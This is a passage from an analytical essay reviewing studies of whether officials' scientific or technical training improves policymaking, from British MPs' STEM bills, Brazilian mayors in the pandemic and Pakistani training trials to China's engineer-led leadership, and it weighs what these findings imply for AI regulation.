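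Myers and Coffé studied an earlier stage of lawmaking in *The impact of a STEM background on MPs' legislative behaviour*. They examined private members' bills, which individual MPs propose independently of the government, in the Parliament of 2015 to 2017. Only 93 of the 541 MPs with a university degree had one in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). MPs with a STEM background were no more likely than others to propose at least one bill on a STEM subject. But those who had both studied and worked in STEM devoted about 35% of their proposals to such bills, compared with 25% for MPs without that background.

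The difference appeared only among MPs who co-sponsored bills, not among those who presented them. Myers and Coffé suggest that other MPs may recruit scientists as co-sponsors to make a bill look better informed. If so, part of the difference would come from colleagues wanting a scientist's name on the bill rather than from the scientist's own goals.

The overall figures also combine very different results for men and women. Among MPs with STEM degrees, 72% of women were likely to propose at least one STEM bill, compared with 30% of men. A STEM degree made women more likely to propose such bills and men less likely. One explanation is that 38 of the 58 STEM bills concerned the life sciences, mostly health care, and female MPs were more likely to have studied or worked in that area. Myers and Coffé also suggest that women who overcame barriers to enter science may care more about it. If the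 first explanation is right, MPs concentrate on the science they know, so more doctors and biologists in Parliament might lead to more health bills without affecting AI policy.

### Science-trained mayors in Brazil's pandemic

*When Science Strikes Back* (Dos Passos and Cubillos, 2023), the study closest to the question of technical training, examines whether Brazilian mayors with a scientific background handled COVID-19 better than other mayors. It covers 98 municipalities where a science-trained candidate came first or second in the 2016 election. The science-trained candidate won in 44 and lost in 54. All 98 winners had the same level of education, so the study compares fields of study instead of making the usual comparison between graduates and non-graduates.

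To count as science-trained, a candidate needed a STEM degree and at least six months in a STEM job. The definition covered engineers, biologists and computer specialists but excluded doctors. Most of the science-trained mayors were civil, agricultural or forestry engineers, so few would have known much about epidemics. Any benefit would have come from how they handled evidence in general, which is also what people hope engineers would bring to AI policy.

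Dos Passos and Cubillos counted hospital admissions and deaths from March to November 2020. In their preferred calculation, electing a science-trained mayor reduced deaths by 103 per 100,000 residents, with a *p*-value of about 0.01. This means that a gap so large would appear about once in a hundred times if the mayor's background made no difference and the method's assumptions held. Hospital admissions fell by 376 per 100,000. The estimate for deaths varied with the window and with whether the calculation adjusted for the mayor's age:

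| Largest winning margin included | Adjusted for mayor's age | Municipalities used | Estimated change in deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | No | 45 | −81 |
| 10 points | Yes | 45 | −84 |
| 5.9 points | No | 29 | −141 |
| 7.5 points (preferred) | Yes | 35 | −103 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but they are implausibly large. The average for all 98 municipalities was only 87 deaths per 100,000. Deaths cannot fall below zero, so a reduction of 103 is possible only if comparable municipalities under other mayors had at least 103 deaths per 100,000. But the municipalities where the science-trained candidate lost averaged 80. The estimated fall in hospital admissions is also larger than the average, which was 315.

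The simple averages run in the other direction. Municipalities with science-trained mayors had 95 deaths per 100,000, against 80 elsewhere, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Regression discontinuity can legitimately reverse a comparison of averages, as the worked example showed. One possible reason here is that mortality was higher in Brazilian municipalities that were both denser and richer, a finding Mattioli and colleagues cite from Chauvin (2024). But the reversal means the result depends heavily on lines fitted to 35 municipalities. The calculation also adjusts for differences between states, which leaves even fewer close comparisons.

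The evidence on how the mayors saved lives has a similar problem. Researchers had surveyed mayors about five measures: mask rules, closures of non-essential businesses, bans on gatherings, limits on public transport and checkpoints on roads into town. Dos Passos and Cubillos estimate that science-trained mayors adopted 2.19 more of these than other mayors in similarly close races, who averaged 3.92. That implies more than six measures out of five. The estimated increase in the share of municipalities with limits on public transport is 116 percentage points, which is impossible, although the margin of error includes possible values from about 77 points upwards. The simple averages are almost the same, at 3.5 measures under science-trained mayors and 3.7 under others.

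Statistically significant estimates from small samples also tend to exaggerate effects. The standard error of the preferred estimate, which measures its typical error from chance, is about 40 deaths per 100,000. An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, so a reduction would be significant in this study only if it was estimated at 78 deaths per 100,000 or more, which is almost the whole death rate under other mayors. If science-trained mayors really prevented 25 deaths per 100,000, any significant estimate of that reduction would be at least three times too large. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would require roughly 670 municipalities with close races, and the study had 35.

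Dos Passos and Cubillos could find degree information for only 188 of 401 candidates (47%), so they trained an algorithm on these candidates to guess whether the others had STEM degrees, using the personal characteristics in public election records. Random errors in these guesses would usually make a real effect look smaller. But if the algorithm relied on characteristics such as age or sex, the estimated effect of a science degree could include the effects of those characteristics. The researchers got similar results when they instead identified scientific training from the occupations candidates had declared to the electoral authorities. By that definition, however, the science-trained mayors were more left-wing and included fewer women.

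Other research on Brazilian mayors shows how easily this kind of result can change. Bruce and colleagues (2022) used close elections to compare male and female mayors in the same pandemic, and estimated that electing a woman reduced deaths by 25.5 per 100,000, according to Inkstick's *Checking in on the pandemic part I*. *Gender and Electoral Incentives* (2022) used the same method and found more deaths under female mayors early in the pandemic and fewer later in 2020. If an effect can change direction within a year, a single small study of a related question deserves little confidence.

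The Brazilian paper began as a master's dissertation, and no journal appears to have published it since its presentation at a conference in June 2023. *Aluno do Insper mostra como a formação em STEM ajudou no combate*, an article by Steiw from Insper, the university where Dos Passos wrote the dissertation, is more cautious than the paper. Steiw writes that the research cannot establish that scientific training caused the better results. Dos Passos and Cubillos do not call for more scientists as mayors, and suggest that giving politicians easier access to research might have the same effect.

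### Competence without a motive

*Public administrators as politicians in office* (Hessami, Häcker and Thomas, 2025) tests whether mayors may have a useful skill but see no reason to use it, using 1,933 mayoral elections in the German state of Hesse between 1993 and 2020. It compares how much money towns received from the state government for visible investment projects under mayors who had worked in local public administration and under mayors who had not. To get this money, a mayor had to submit an extensive application, which ought to be easier for someone with administrative experience.

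On average, the former administrators won no more money than the others. They won more when they were ideologically aligned with the town council, and the researchers conclude that alignment gave them a stronger motive to apply. But elections also decide which mayors have an aligned council, so towns with aligned mayors may differ in other ways. Still, the result resembles Gailmard and Patty's argument that officials invest in expertise only when they expect to be able to use it.

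Applications are a better test of competence than deaths or economic growth because a mayor's office controls how it fills them in, and administrative experience plainly helps with that task. Administrative experience is not technical training, but if it makes no difference to applications on average, an engineering degree is unlikely to improve AI policy by itself. An engineer may have little reason to draft a good AI bill if the legislature's leaders do not want one.

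### Applying the findings to AI rules

These studies would be hard to repeat for AI rules. Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities and Italy more than 7,900, each with its own mayor and its own count of deaths. Far fewer governments make AI laws, even counting American states and the EU along with national governments, and many people vote on each law. An engineer who narrowly wins a seat in a state legislature gains one vote among dozens or hundreds, which is rarely enough to change a law. A researcher could count the AI bills that such legislators sponsor, as Myers and Coffé did for British science bills. But scientists and engineers hold at most 94 state legislative seats in the United States, and only some of them will have won close races, so the sample could easily be as small as the Brazilian one.

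The pandemic studies also measured deaths, which almost everyone wanted to reduce, even though mayors disagreed about restrictions. An AI rule may reduce one risk while raising costs or limiting what people can do, and there is no agreed way to combine these effects into one measure. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the direction of legal change without judging whether the change was good. A similar index for AI could show whether leaders with technical training prefer stricter or looser rules, but not which rules are better.

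Scientific advice was also clearer in the pandemic than it is on AI. Health experts recommended measures such as masks and distancing, so a mayor who trusted them knew roughly what to do. AI experts disagree about which dangers are most serious and what governments should do about them, so an official who respects expert advice would still have to choose which experts to believe.

The Italian result is the best reason to expect some benefit. The effect appeared when the virus was new and guidance was scarce, and much of AI policy is still at that stage. But mayors had to act within days and could do a good deal on their own authority. Legislatures usually spend months or years on an AI law, with help from committees, lawyers and outside witnesses, so officials without technical training have time to learn. The closest equivalent to the first wave would be an emergency in which one official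 had to decide quickly, for example whether to shut down a dangerous AI system already in use.

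## Trials that train officials or give them evidence

Trials offer the clearest evidence of a training effect because researchers can assign short courses by lottery, which they cannot do with degrees. They have run trials of courses in economics, statistics and the use of AI. Most of the trials measured officials' attitudes, test scores or choices in an exercise, not the rules officials later wrote.

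### An econometrics course for Pakistani officials

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tested whether a course in econometrics, the statistical study of economic data, made officials more willing to seek and use evidence. They worked with the academy that trains Pakistan's elite civil servants. About 200 of the 15,000 people who sit the entrance exam each year win places. The paper calls the participants deputy ministers, but they were trainees who had just entered the service, with an average age of about 27. The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as well past the beginning of their careers, which does not fit the academy's records.

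In October 2020, the trainees each asked for one of two books. *Mastering 'Metrics*, an econometrics book by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, explains how randomised trials and similar methods separate causes from coincidences. *Mindsight*, a self-help book, served as the placebo. A lottery then assigned the books, giving trainees a 60% chance of getting *Mastering 'Metrics* if they had asked for it and a 15% chance if they had asked for *Mindsight*. People who want to read about statistics may differ from people who don't, so the researchers adjusted their results for each trainee's choice.

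The trainees wrote a 1,500-word summary of their book and a second essay on how they would apply it in their jobs. In March 2021, each group watched and discussed a 30-minute lecture by an author of its book. The work counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, and the best essays won shopping vouchers.

After the course, the econometrics group rated the importance of quantitative analysis in policymaking about 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale than the placebo group, whose average was about 3. The two groups' ratings of qualitative evidence did not differ significantly. The econometrics group also scored higher on the academy's own assessments, by 0.8 standard deviations in research methods and 0.5 in public policy. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.) The researchers had not requested these assessments, so the trainees had little reason to tailor their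 answers to the study. But the research methods assessment covered hypothesis testing and regression, so a course in econometrics ought to help with it.

The policy exercise came in May 2021. Each official imagined running Kuchlak, a poor district in Balochistan, with enough money either to put computer labs in schools or to treat schoolchildren for worms. The officials made an initial choice and estimated how much deworming would raise children's earnings 20 years later, guessing about 5% on average. They then read a short summary of a trial that had found a 13% increase, and chose again. The instructions recommended the computer labs, to discourage officials from choosing deworming just to please the researchers.

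The share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80% among trained officials whose first guess had been below 13%. Those who had guessed higher did not change their choice. The placebo group's estimates barely changed.

The researchers also asked how much public money the officials would spend on three kinds of information: a randomised trial, a simple comparison of schools with and without each programme, and advice from a senior bureaucrat. The officials answered both before and after reading the deworming results.

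| Information | Placebo group's average offer before reading the results (rupees) | Effect of training | Placebo group's average offer afterwards (rupees) | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 225,000 | +337% | 929,000 | +150% |
| Simple comparison of schools | 110,000 | −49% | 94,000 | −37% |
| Senior bureaucrat's advice | 168,000 | +6% (not significant) | 116,000 | −2% (not significant) |

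The 300% increase in willingness to pay for trials that Mehmood and colleagues highlight comes from the first round of answers. The increase was about half as large in the second round because the placebo group's offers had quadrupled. Officials without the training evidently wanted more causal evidence once they had seen an example, although the researchers describe them as unresponsive to it.

The finding of "no change" for bureaucrats' advice is uncertain, because the margin of error in the first round runs from a fall of about 50% to a rise of more than 60%. In their later summaries, the researchers call all these amounts "stated" valuations, and nobody seems to have spent any money. Even the trained officials offered only about $6,000 on average before they read the results, an amount that would not pay for a serious trial of a school programme.

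### Problems with the Pakistani evidence

A paper on the trial has circulated since 2021 but has not been published in a peer-reviewed journal. Mehmood (2024) lists it as submitted. As of June 2026, Mehmood's web page listed no publication of it, and it is missing from RePEc's *Sultan Mehmood*, an entry in an index of economics research. There appears to be no correction, retraction or independent replication. The Institute for Replication, which checks published social science, has issued reports on two of Mehmood's other papers, but it could not easily check this one because the data are not public.

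Researchers register trials in advance so that they cannot pick out the favourable results afterwards. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered this trial in December 2022, more than a year after they had circulated the main findings. The late registration also weakens the most striking follow-up result. In a conference abstract from June 2022, Mehmood (2022) reported that a year after the course, trained officials were twice as likely to choose policies backed by trials and tripled the funding for them. According to slides by Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023), the officials made these budget recommendations as part of their jobs, and training had no effect on recommendations for policies without trial evidence. Recommendations about real budgets would be better evidence than the exercise, but the researchers registered an effect on deworming policy as a hypothesis to test after they had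 already reported one.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how many officials dropped out, reporting "essentially no attrition" in one place and a loss of roughly 10% in another. The trial enrolled 213 officials, but the analysis covers 190 for attitudes and exams and 180 for willingness to pay, losses of 11% and 15%. A separate table gives dropout rates in the placebo group of 9% for the attitude questions and 6% for the deworming exercise, with no significant difference between the groups. Those rates are too low to account for the missing officials, though gaps in the background data might explain some of them.

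For the exam results, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 standard deviations or more, not the 0.23 that Mehmood and colleagues calculate for a trial of this size. The smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is about 2.8 times its standard error, and the standard errors for these results were between 0.17 and 0.19. The effects on attitudes and research methods are well above 0.5. The trial would often have missed smaller true effects, and those that did reach significance would tend to look larger than they were, as with the science-trained mayors in Brazil.

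The summary of the deworming trial wrongly told officials that children who received deworming got up to three additional years of schooling. The original study, a 20-year follow-up of Kenyan children by Hamory and colleagues (2021), compared children who had received two to three additional years of *deworming*. The trained officials still moved towards the result. They could hardly have spotted the error from a three-line summary, but the exercise rewarded them for accepting a trial's result without giving them a chance to question it.

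A careful official might also have asked how common worms were in Kuchlak, because the benefit of treatment depends on how many children need it. Nearly all pupils were infected in the area where the Kenyan children lived. Reviews that pool many deworming trials have found little or no effect on growth or school performance, so specialists still argue about mass treatment. The officials' choice of deworming after reading one favourable result shows that they had learned to respect trials, but it is uncertain whether they chose the better policy.

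The course taught the standard of evidence of one school of economics, which ranks randomised trials well above other comparisons. The outcomes largely measure whether officials adopted that standard. Wanting a trial counted as success, as did offering less for the simple comparison of schools, which in the exercise favoured computer labs. Trials of AI rules hardly exist, so officials have to work with incident reports, audits, companies' test results and comparisons between places. An official who had learned to discount everything except trials could have almost no evidence to use, or could delay acting until better evidence arrived.

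Chen and colleagues designed a second experiment that could have resolved some of these doubts. They assigned tax officers to econometrics or placebo training, then gave each officer a summary of either a trial or a weaker study on whether reminder letters increase tax payments. If the course improved judgement, trained officers should have responded more to the trial than to the weaker study. They also planned to measure how many letters the officers sent and how much tax they collected. In January 2023 they had data from 230 officers but had not finished the analysis, and no results seem to have appeared since.

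Trainees at the academy also respond to courses with no technical content. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *Altruism in governance*, found that teaching junior officials that empathy is useful increased their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. Their blood donations doubled, though only when blood banks asked for their exact blood type. Young officials whose grades affect their postings may adopt whatever the academy teaches them. A senior regulator with settled views and no exam to pass might respond much less to either course.

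### Giving officials evidence without training them

Showing officials research may be enough to get them to use it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay for the results of studies and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued large studies more than small ones without having been given a course in statistics. But they did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries, which can matter when a mayor has to decide whether a result will hold locally.

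In the second experiment, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters increase tax payments. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. The increase is much smaller than the 40 points in the Pakistani exercise, but it measures what local governments did, not choices in an exercise, which don't require finding a budget or persuading the tax office.

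*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley et al., 2021) tested a similar approach in the US Congress. It put randomly selected congressional offices in touch with researchers on child and family policy, a lighter arrangement than the fellowships that place scientists on congressional staff. These offices later introduced about 23% more bills containing research language than the comparison offices did, and they reported valuing research more for understanding issues. But a bill can cite research and still be badly designed, or cite only the research that suits its sponsor, so this measure has the same weakness as counting technical terms in AI legislation.

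Information can also help officials decide where to act. *Data and Policy Decisions* evaluated a smartphone app that sent health inspectors' reports on rural clinics in Pakistan to senior officials. When the app highlighted poorly performing clinics on a supervisor's dashboard, doctors' attendance rose by 75%. With the app, inspectors visited clinics 104% more often after six months but only 44% more often after a year, and the later difference was not statistically significant.

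Reminder letters and absent doctors are easy cases, because the evidence points to one inexpensive action and few people object to it. AI policy has few such cases. A legislator who reads that a hiring tool rejects more women than men still has to choose between a ban, an audit requirement and a right of appeal, and no trial has compared the three. Training might help more than a research summary there, because officials have to work out what incomplete evidence implies. These experiments cannot show whether it would, because they tested only information and did not compare it with a course.

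### Biased reasoning among trained professionals

Staff at international development agencies already have the kind of training that the Pakistani trial provided. Many hold advanced degrees in economics, and their employers expect them to use evidence impartially. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, ran experiments with staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. In one experiment, participants drew a conclusion from a table of numbers. Some were told that the table showed the effects of a skin cream, and others that it showed the effects of a minimum wage. The arithmetic was the same, but staff made more mistakes when the table was about the minimum wage, and their mistakes tended to follow their political views.

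Staff also made different choices about identical outcomes depending on whether the researchers described them as gains or losses. In a further experiment, discussion with colleagues appeared to reduce some of these biases. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* similarly finds that legislative procedures may correct individual legislators' beliefs. The experiment on discussion suggests that an agency might gain as much from better internal debate as from more courses.

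*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, by Vivalt and Coville, found two other errors among policymakers and practitioners who read programme evaluation results. They changed their views more in response to good news about a programme than to bad news. They also paid too little attention to an estimate's uncertainty, so an imprecise result could change their views nearly as much as a precise one.

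Both errors matter for the Pakistani results. The trained officials changed their policy choice when the trial's result was better than they expected, but not when it was worse. That may have been reasonable, since a 13% rise in earnings is large and could justify deworming even to someone who expected more. But a preference for good news would produce the same pattern. The summary gave no margin of error, so the exercise could not show whether the course had taught officials to weigh uncertainty.

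Training may still be useful. The staff who misread the minimum wage table did better with the skin cream table, so they had the skill but failed to apply it to a subject they cared about. People who work on AI policy often hold strong views about it, so a trained official might read a safety test about medical software correctly but be less careful with one about a company they distrust.

### Economics courses for American judges

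From the 1970s, the legal scholar Henry Manne ran economics courses of about two weeks for US federal judges, with money from businesses and conservative foundations. Almost half of federal judges eventually attended. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu compared attendees' decisions, before and after the course, with those of judges who had not attended. They used published opinions from the federal appeals courts and about a million criminal sentences.

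After the course, judges used more economic language and ruled in a more conservative direction in economic cases. They ruled against regulatory agencies more often, favoured weaker antitrust enforcement and imposed longer criminal sentences. Mehmood and colleagues cite an estimate from the study that economics training explains up to 30% of the judiciary's recent shift towards economic conservatism. (Daniel Chen is an author of both papers.)

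Judges chose whether to attend, so this was not a trial. A judge who was already becoming more conservative might have been more likely to sign up. But comparing the same judges before and after the course removes differences that stay fixed over a career, such as which president appointed them. Courts also mostly assign cases without regard to which judges have taken a course. The evidence for a training effect is better here than in most studies of politicians' degrees.

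The judges' experience suggests that a course can produce a professional tilt, which comes from selection in Gailmard and Patty's model. Baye and Wright found that parties appealed less often against antitrust judges with economics training. Another possible explanation for this is that those judges had moved towards a view already held in the appeals courts, where many judges had taken the same course.

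Judges could have learned something true about markets and applied it correctly, in which case the conservative shift would partly be an improvement. A critic of the course would call the same shift a mistake, and researchers cannot tell from the voting record which view is right.

A much shorter course has produced much weaker results. For *Strengthening Judicial Independence*, Kayani and Shah (2026) gave about 180 Pakistani judges four hours of economics training over two days in December 2025. Half took a test of judicial rationality before the course and half afterwards. The judges tested afterwards did better in at least one of the researchers' statistical models, but a result that depends on the choice of model is fragile. The study did not examine the judges' rulings. Kayani and Shah suggest that the length and depth of the course may have affected their findings.

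### Experiments with AI

The largest experiment on how legislators respond to information about AI tested emails rather than training. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, to email more than 7,300 US state legislators. Some received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a comparison group received a more general message. The researchers counted it as engagement if a legislator's office clicked a link in the email, or if someone registered for or attended an online seminar.

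Stories and expert information increased engagement by about the same amount, even on such a technical subject. But the experiment measured only the first step towards a policy. A click takes a second and may come from an assistant, and it does not show whether the legislator understood the material or used it in a bill. If stories attract as much attention as expertise, legislators may spend their limited time on the most vivid AI problems, even if others are more serious.

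The closest test of AI training for senior officials again comes from Pakistan. In *AI Education as State Capacity*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen randomly assigned elite civil servants to workshops on AI. The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and led them to allocate more money to digitisation. In a second lottery, the researchers exposed some officials to activism about AI fairness, which reduced both their willingness to adopt AI and the money they allocated to digitisation. On an online platform where citizens report problems to officials, the workshops improved dispute resolution and citizens' ratings, especially in land disputes, while exposure to the activism made both worse.

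Officials in both groups learned something about AI, but the two groups moved in opposite directions. The effect of AI training is therefore hard to predict without knowing who teaches the course and what it covers. A workshop that presents AI mainly as a way to improve services may make officials want more of it, while one about discrimination may make them want less. The results on land disputes suggest that enthusiasm had practical benefits in that setting, but citizens' ratings would not show whether an official had overlooked a biased system that few people knew about.

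The workshops appear to have been short. The registration for what seems to be the same trial, *Training Policymakers in AI* (2021), lists start and end dates of 9 and 10 November 2021. That was a year before ChatGPT's release, so the officials were learning about an earlier generation of AI. As of June 2026, the paper was under revision for the *Journal of Development Economics*.

Training officials to use AI is now common, but it differs from training them to regulate it. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector Is Lack* (2026) describes a 20-hour course for public servants in Brazil's Federal District. Only one of its five classes covers the limitations, risks and ethics of AI. The other four cover the technology, its platforms, its uses in government and how to write prompts. Someone who finishes such a course may summarise a consultation faster without being any better at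 judging a developer's safety claims.

Courses of this kind can still change how officials work. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for Pakistani trial judges that searches a library of about 129,000 rulings and laws. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first group of 1,197 judges received the assistant and six 90-minute lectures on using it. The second group of 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took the general course without the assistant.

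Judges who received the specific lectures used JudgeGPT four times as much as those who had the tool but took only the general course. They also used it more for bounded tasks, such as improving a text, and less for open legal questions, where errors are harder to catch. Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. Case totals were available only by district, so this estimate is less certain than a comparison of individual judges would be. The comparison between the two courses is more useful for training policy, because both groups had the same tool and the general course achieved much less.

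### What a trial of AI training would need to measure

A useful trial would give officials tasks that resemble regulating AI. Each official could receive a company's safety report in which the researchers had planted several errors, such as a test that the model had already seen during its development. The researchers would count the errors officials found and the sound claims they wrongly rejected. Without the second count, a course that only made officials more suspicious would look like a success.

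Officials could then draft or amend a short rule, and a panel that did not know who had taken the course would grade the drafts. The panel should include enforcement staff, lawyers, engineers and people the rule would affect, because engineers alone might reward the style that engineers had taught. The JudgeGPT researchers checked their own grading against human experts. They had an AI model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course, then gave the pairs to two experienced lawyers. The model agreed with the lawyers' combined judgement 71% of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73%), which suggests that any measure of quality will be rough.

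The researchers could test durability by keeping the drafts for a year and then checking them against AI systems that companies had released in the meantime. They would record which systems each definition wrongly covered or missed.

The trial would have to record officials' accuracy separately from whether they favour looser or stricter rules. A single course could not separate the effect of the technical material from the effect of the teachers. One way to do so is to run two versions of the course with the same technical content, one taught by people from AI companies and the other by people who work for critics of the industry. If both groups found more errors but one wrote looser rules and the other stricter ones, the material would have improved the officials' judgement and the teachers would have changed the officials' goals.

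The comparison group should take a course of equal length on drafting and enforcement instead of going untrained. This would show whether AI expertise helps more than ordinary regulatory skill. A third group could have an expert on call, to test whether access to advice works as well as training. The results from Brazil and the US Congress make it plausible that it would.

Such a trial would need about 500 officials, split into two equal groups, to reliably detect an improvement of 0.25 standard deviations. Each further group would add about 250. Officials usually write rules in teams, so the trial may have to treat each drafting team as one unit, which would raise the number of people needed several times over. No single AI agency employs enough policy staff, so several governments would have to take part, or the trial would have to recruit from state legislatures and general regulators.

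Finally, the researchers would need to follow officials back to their jobs and look at what they asked companies, what amendments they proposed and whether their superiors accepted those amendments. A trained official could do well on classroom tests but have no effect on a rule if superiors reject the official's advice.

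## China's engineer-led leadership as a historical case

Researchers can test a training course for officials in a trial, but they have to look to history to study a country led by engineers. China is one such case. Its Communist Party filled most of its top posts with engineers between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, and later replaced most of them with people trained in other fields. If leaders' technical training changes policy, Chinese policy should have changed as the share of engineers among its leaders rose and fell. Much else in China changed over the same decades, so comparisons between periods are only suggestive.

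### The rise, fall and partial return of engineers

The party's Central Committee has about 200 full members, plus alternates. The two bodies above it are the Politburo, with about 25 members, and the Politburo Standing Committee, whose seven or nine members make the most important decisions.

Cheng Li (2022), in *Chinese Technocrats 2.0*, counts leaders as technocrats only if they studied engineering or natural science and also worked in a technical profession. Li Peng, who oversaw electric power and later became premier, was the only government minister who met this definition in 1982. Li and White (2003) report in *The Sixteenth Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* that by 1997, technocrats were 70% of ministers, 74% of provincial party secretaries and 77% of governors. All seven members of that year's Standing Committee had degrees in science or engineering, according to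 the South China Morning Post's *China's technocrats blast off*.

The decline began in the Central Committee and reached the top leadership later. The table's Standing Committee figures come from the South China Morning Post, and the rest come from Cheng Li, except the Central Committee's 1997 share, which comes from Li and White.

| Year | Standing Committee members with a science or engineering degree | Technocrats in the Politburo | Technocrats among full Central Committee members |
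|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | – | – | 2% |
| 1987 | – | – | about 20% |
| 1997 | 7 of 7 | – | 52% |
| 2002 | 8 of 9 | 18 of 24 | 45% |
| 2007 | 7 of 9 | 13 of 25 | 31% |
| 2012 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 25 | 22% |
| 2017 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 25 | 18% |

Most of the fall happened under Hu Jintao, a hydraulic engineer who led the party from 2002 to 2012. Hu promoted many people from the Communist Youth League, who had often studied economics, law, management or party affairs. MacroPolo's *The Return of The Technocrats in Chinese Politics* (2022) adds that the Cultural Revolution had kept many officials of that generation out of university, so there were fewer engineers to choose from.

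Engineers made a partial return in 2022, under Xi Jinping. Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders* describes five new Politburo members with backgrounds in military industry. Yuan Jiajun had commanded China's crewed spaceflight programme, Ma Xingrui had run the country's main space company, Zhang Guoqing had run an arms manufacturer, and Li Ganjie was a nuclear engineer. The fifth, Liu Guozhong, had studied artillery but left the industry for local politics at 28. Yu's *China's new scientists* (2023) also counts five scientists among the newcomers, but includes the environmental engineer Chen Jining instead of Liu.

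The Central Committee also gained academicians, senior researchers who hold a lifetime title from the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Their number doubled from 15 in 2012 to 30 in 2022, according to The Star's *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top*, but 23 of the 30 were alternates and none sat in the Politburo. One alternate, Chen Jie, is an AI specialist who became vice-minister for education. The education minister, Huai Jinpeng, is a computer scientist. China therefore has some AI expertise near the top of government, though these two officials work on education.

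### Why published shares conflict

Figures for the same year can look contradictory because researchers count different groups. In 2002, engineers and scientists held nearly every seat on the Standing Committee, three-quarters of the Politburo and less than half of the Central Committee. Li and White count all nine Standing Committee members as engineers, while the newspaper gives a different count.

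Who counts as an engineer also depends on whether the test is a degree or a career. The South China Morning Post and Cheng Li each count one engineer on the 2012 Standing Committee, but they count different people. The newspaper counts Xi, who studied chemical engineering. Cheng Li excludes people who never practised and counts Yu Zhengsheng, who worked as an engineer early in life. A count by degree should have included both men.

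Later studies can also change how a leader is counted. Li and White use only the graduate subject when it differs from the first degree, so they class Xi under law because of his later doctorate. They also count separately 38 members of the 2002 Central Committee with a military education, including military engineers. If all 38 counted as technically trained, the technically trained share would rise from 46% to 65%. The treatment of military education matters more for the leaders of 2022, several of whom studied military engineering.

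Some differences between published figures are only arithmetic. For 1987, Li and White list 34 technocrats on the Central Committee and give their share as 26%. The committee had 175 full members that year, so the share should be 19%, which matches Cheng Li's later figure.

### Why the party promoted engineers

Most of the Chinese Communist Party's early leaders were former peasants who got their education largely in war. The share of the Central Committee that had been to college rose from about a quarter in 1977 to almost all in 2002. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from 1978, needed people who could run a modern economy. Dan Wang's *Breakneck* (2025) describes Deng's promotion of engineers as a reaction to Mao Zedong's misrule.

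Mao wanted officials to be "red and expert", meaning loyal to the party as well as competent, and later leaders kept this requirement but worded it differently. Asia Society stresses that loyalty still counts most. From the 1940s, party elders sent their children to study engineering, mostly in the Soviet Union, and in the 1950s many went to the party's own military engineering institute in Harbin. Military engineering schools still investigate applicants' political backgrounds, and employers in the industry do so again. Zhang Guoqing and Li Ganjie both joined the party as third-year undergraduates.

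The sociologist Joel Andreas, in *Rise of the Red Engineers* (2009), traces the engineers in power to a merger of the party's own officials and the older educated elite, two groups that Mao had attacked in the Cultural Revolution. In both accounts, the party chose engineers partly for their politics and connections. This is a strong selection effect, because the engineers who reached the top were the ones the party already trusted. Their decisions may therefore show little about what engineering school teaches.

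Some observers think Xi favoured engineers because they had no factions of their own. Zhang Lifan, a political commentator quoted by the South China Morning Post, said former aerospace engineers had few ties to existing party factions and might care less about power struggles. Yu calls the scientists "outsiders" who had spent most of their careers away from local interests, and expects them to side with the national leadership. Yet engineers can form networks among themselves. Li and White describe a clique of graduates from Tsinghua University, an elite engineering school. Five of the 24 full Politburo members of 2002 had attended it. Ma and Yuan worked together for five years at a space company, and the Chinese public speaks of a "military-industrial gang".

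If the engineers lack independent support, they may have little power to change a policy Xi wants. Gailmard and Patty's model implies that expertise affects policy only when experts have discretion, and these officials owe their positions to him.

The older generation may not have had much technical expertise to apply. Asia Society calls "technocrat" a misleading label for many leaders of the 1990s and 2000s because they had spent much of their lives in Mao's political campaigns and their technical knowledge was out of date when they reached high office. Li and White note that the nine Standing Committee members of 2002 had spent most of their careers as party functionaries.

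### Wang's engineering state

Wang contrasts China, an "engineering state" that tries to solve its problems through building or control, with the United States, a "lawyerly society" in which procedures and lawsuits can stop almost anything. The engineering state builds railways and factories quickly but may also treat people as material, while the lawyerly society protects rights but has trouble building homes or transport. Nearly half of US senators have practised law, so the contrast fits the two countries' leaders at least roughly. Wang judges that the one-child policy caused more social pain than anything else the engineering state did in the past half-century, and he does not present engineers as simply better rulers.

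The timing does not fit a simple claim that technocrats' training caused China's emphasis on industry and construction. If it had, that emphasis should have weakened as their Politburo seats fell from 18 in 2002 to two in 2017. But in 2015, when only four of the 25 members were technocrats, China introduced Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to lead the world in ten advanced industries. Yu also shows that research spending rose quickly as a share of the economy from 2015, years before the scientists arrived in 2022.

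Wang could answer that engineers had already shaped China's ministries, universities and planning methods, which continued without them. That is plausible, but it would make the training of current officials less important. A country that wanted the same results would have to copy the institutions, and hiring engineers might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

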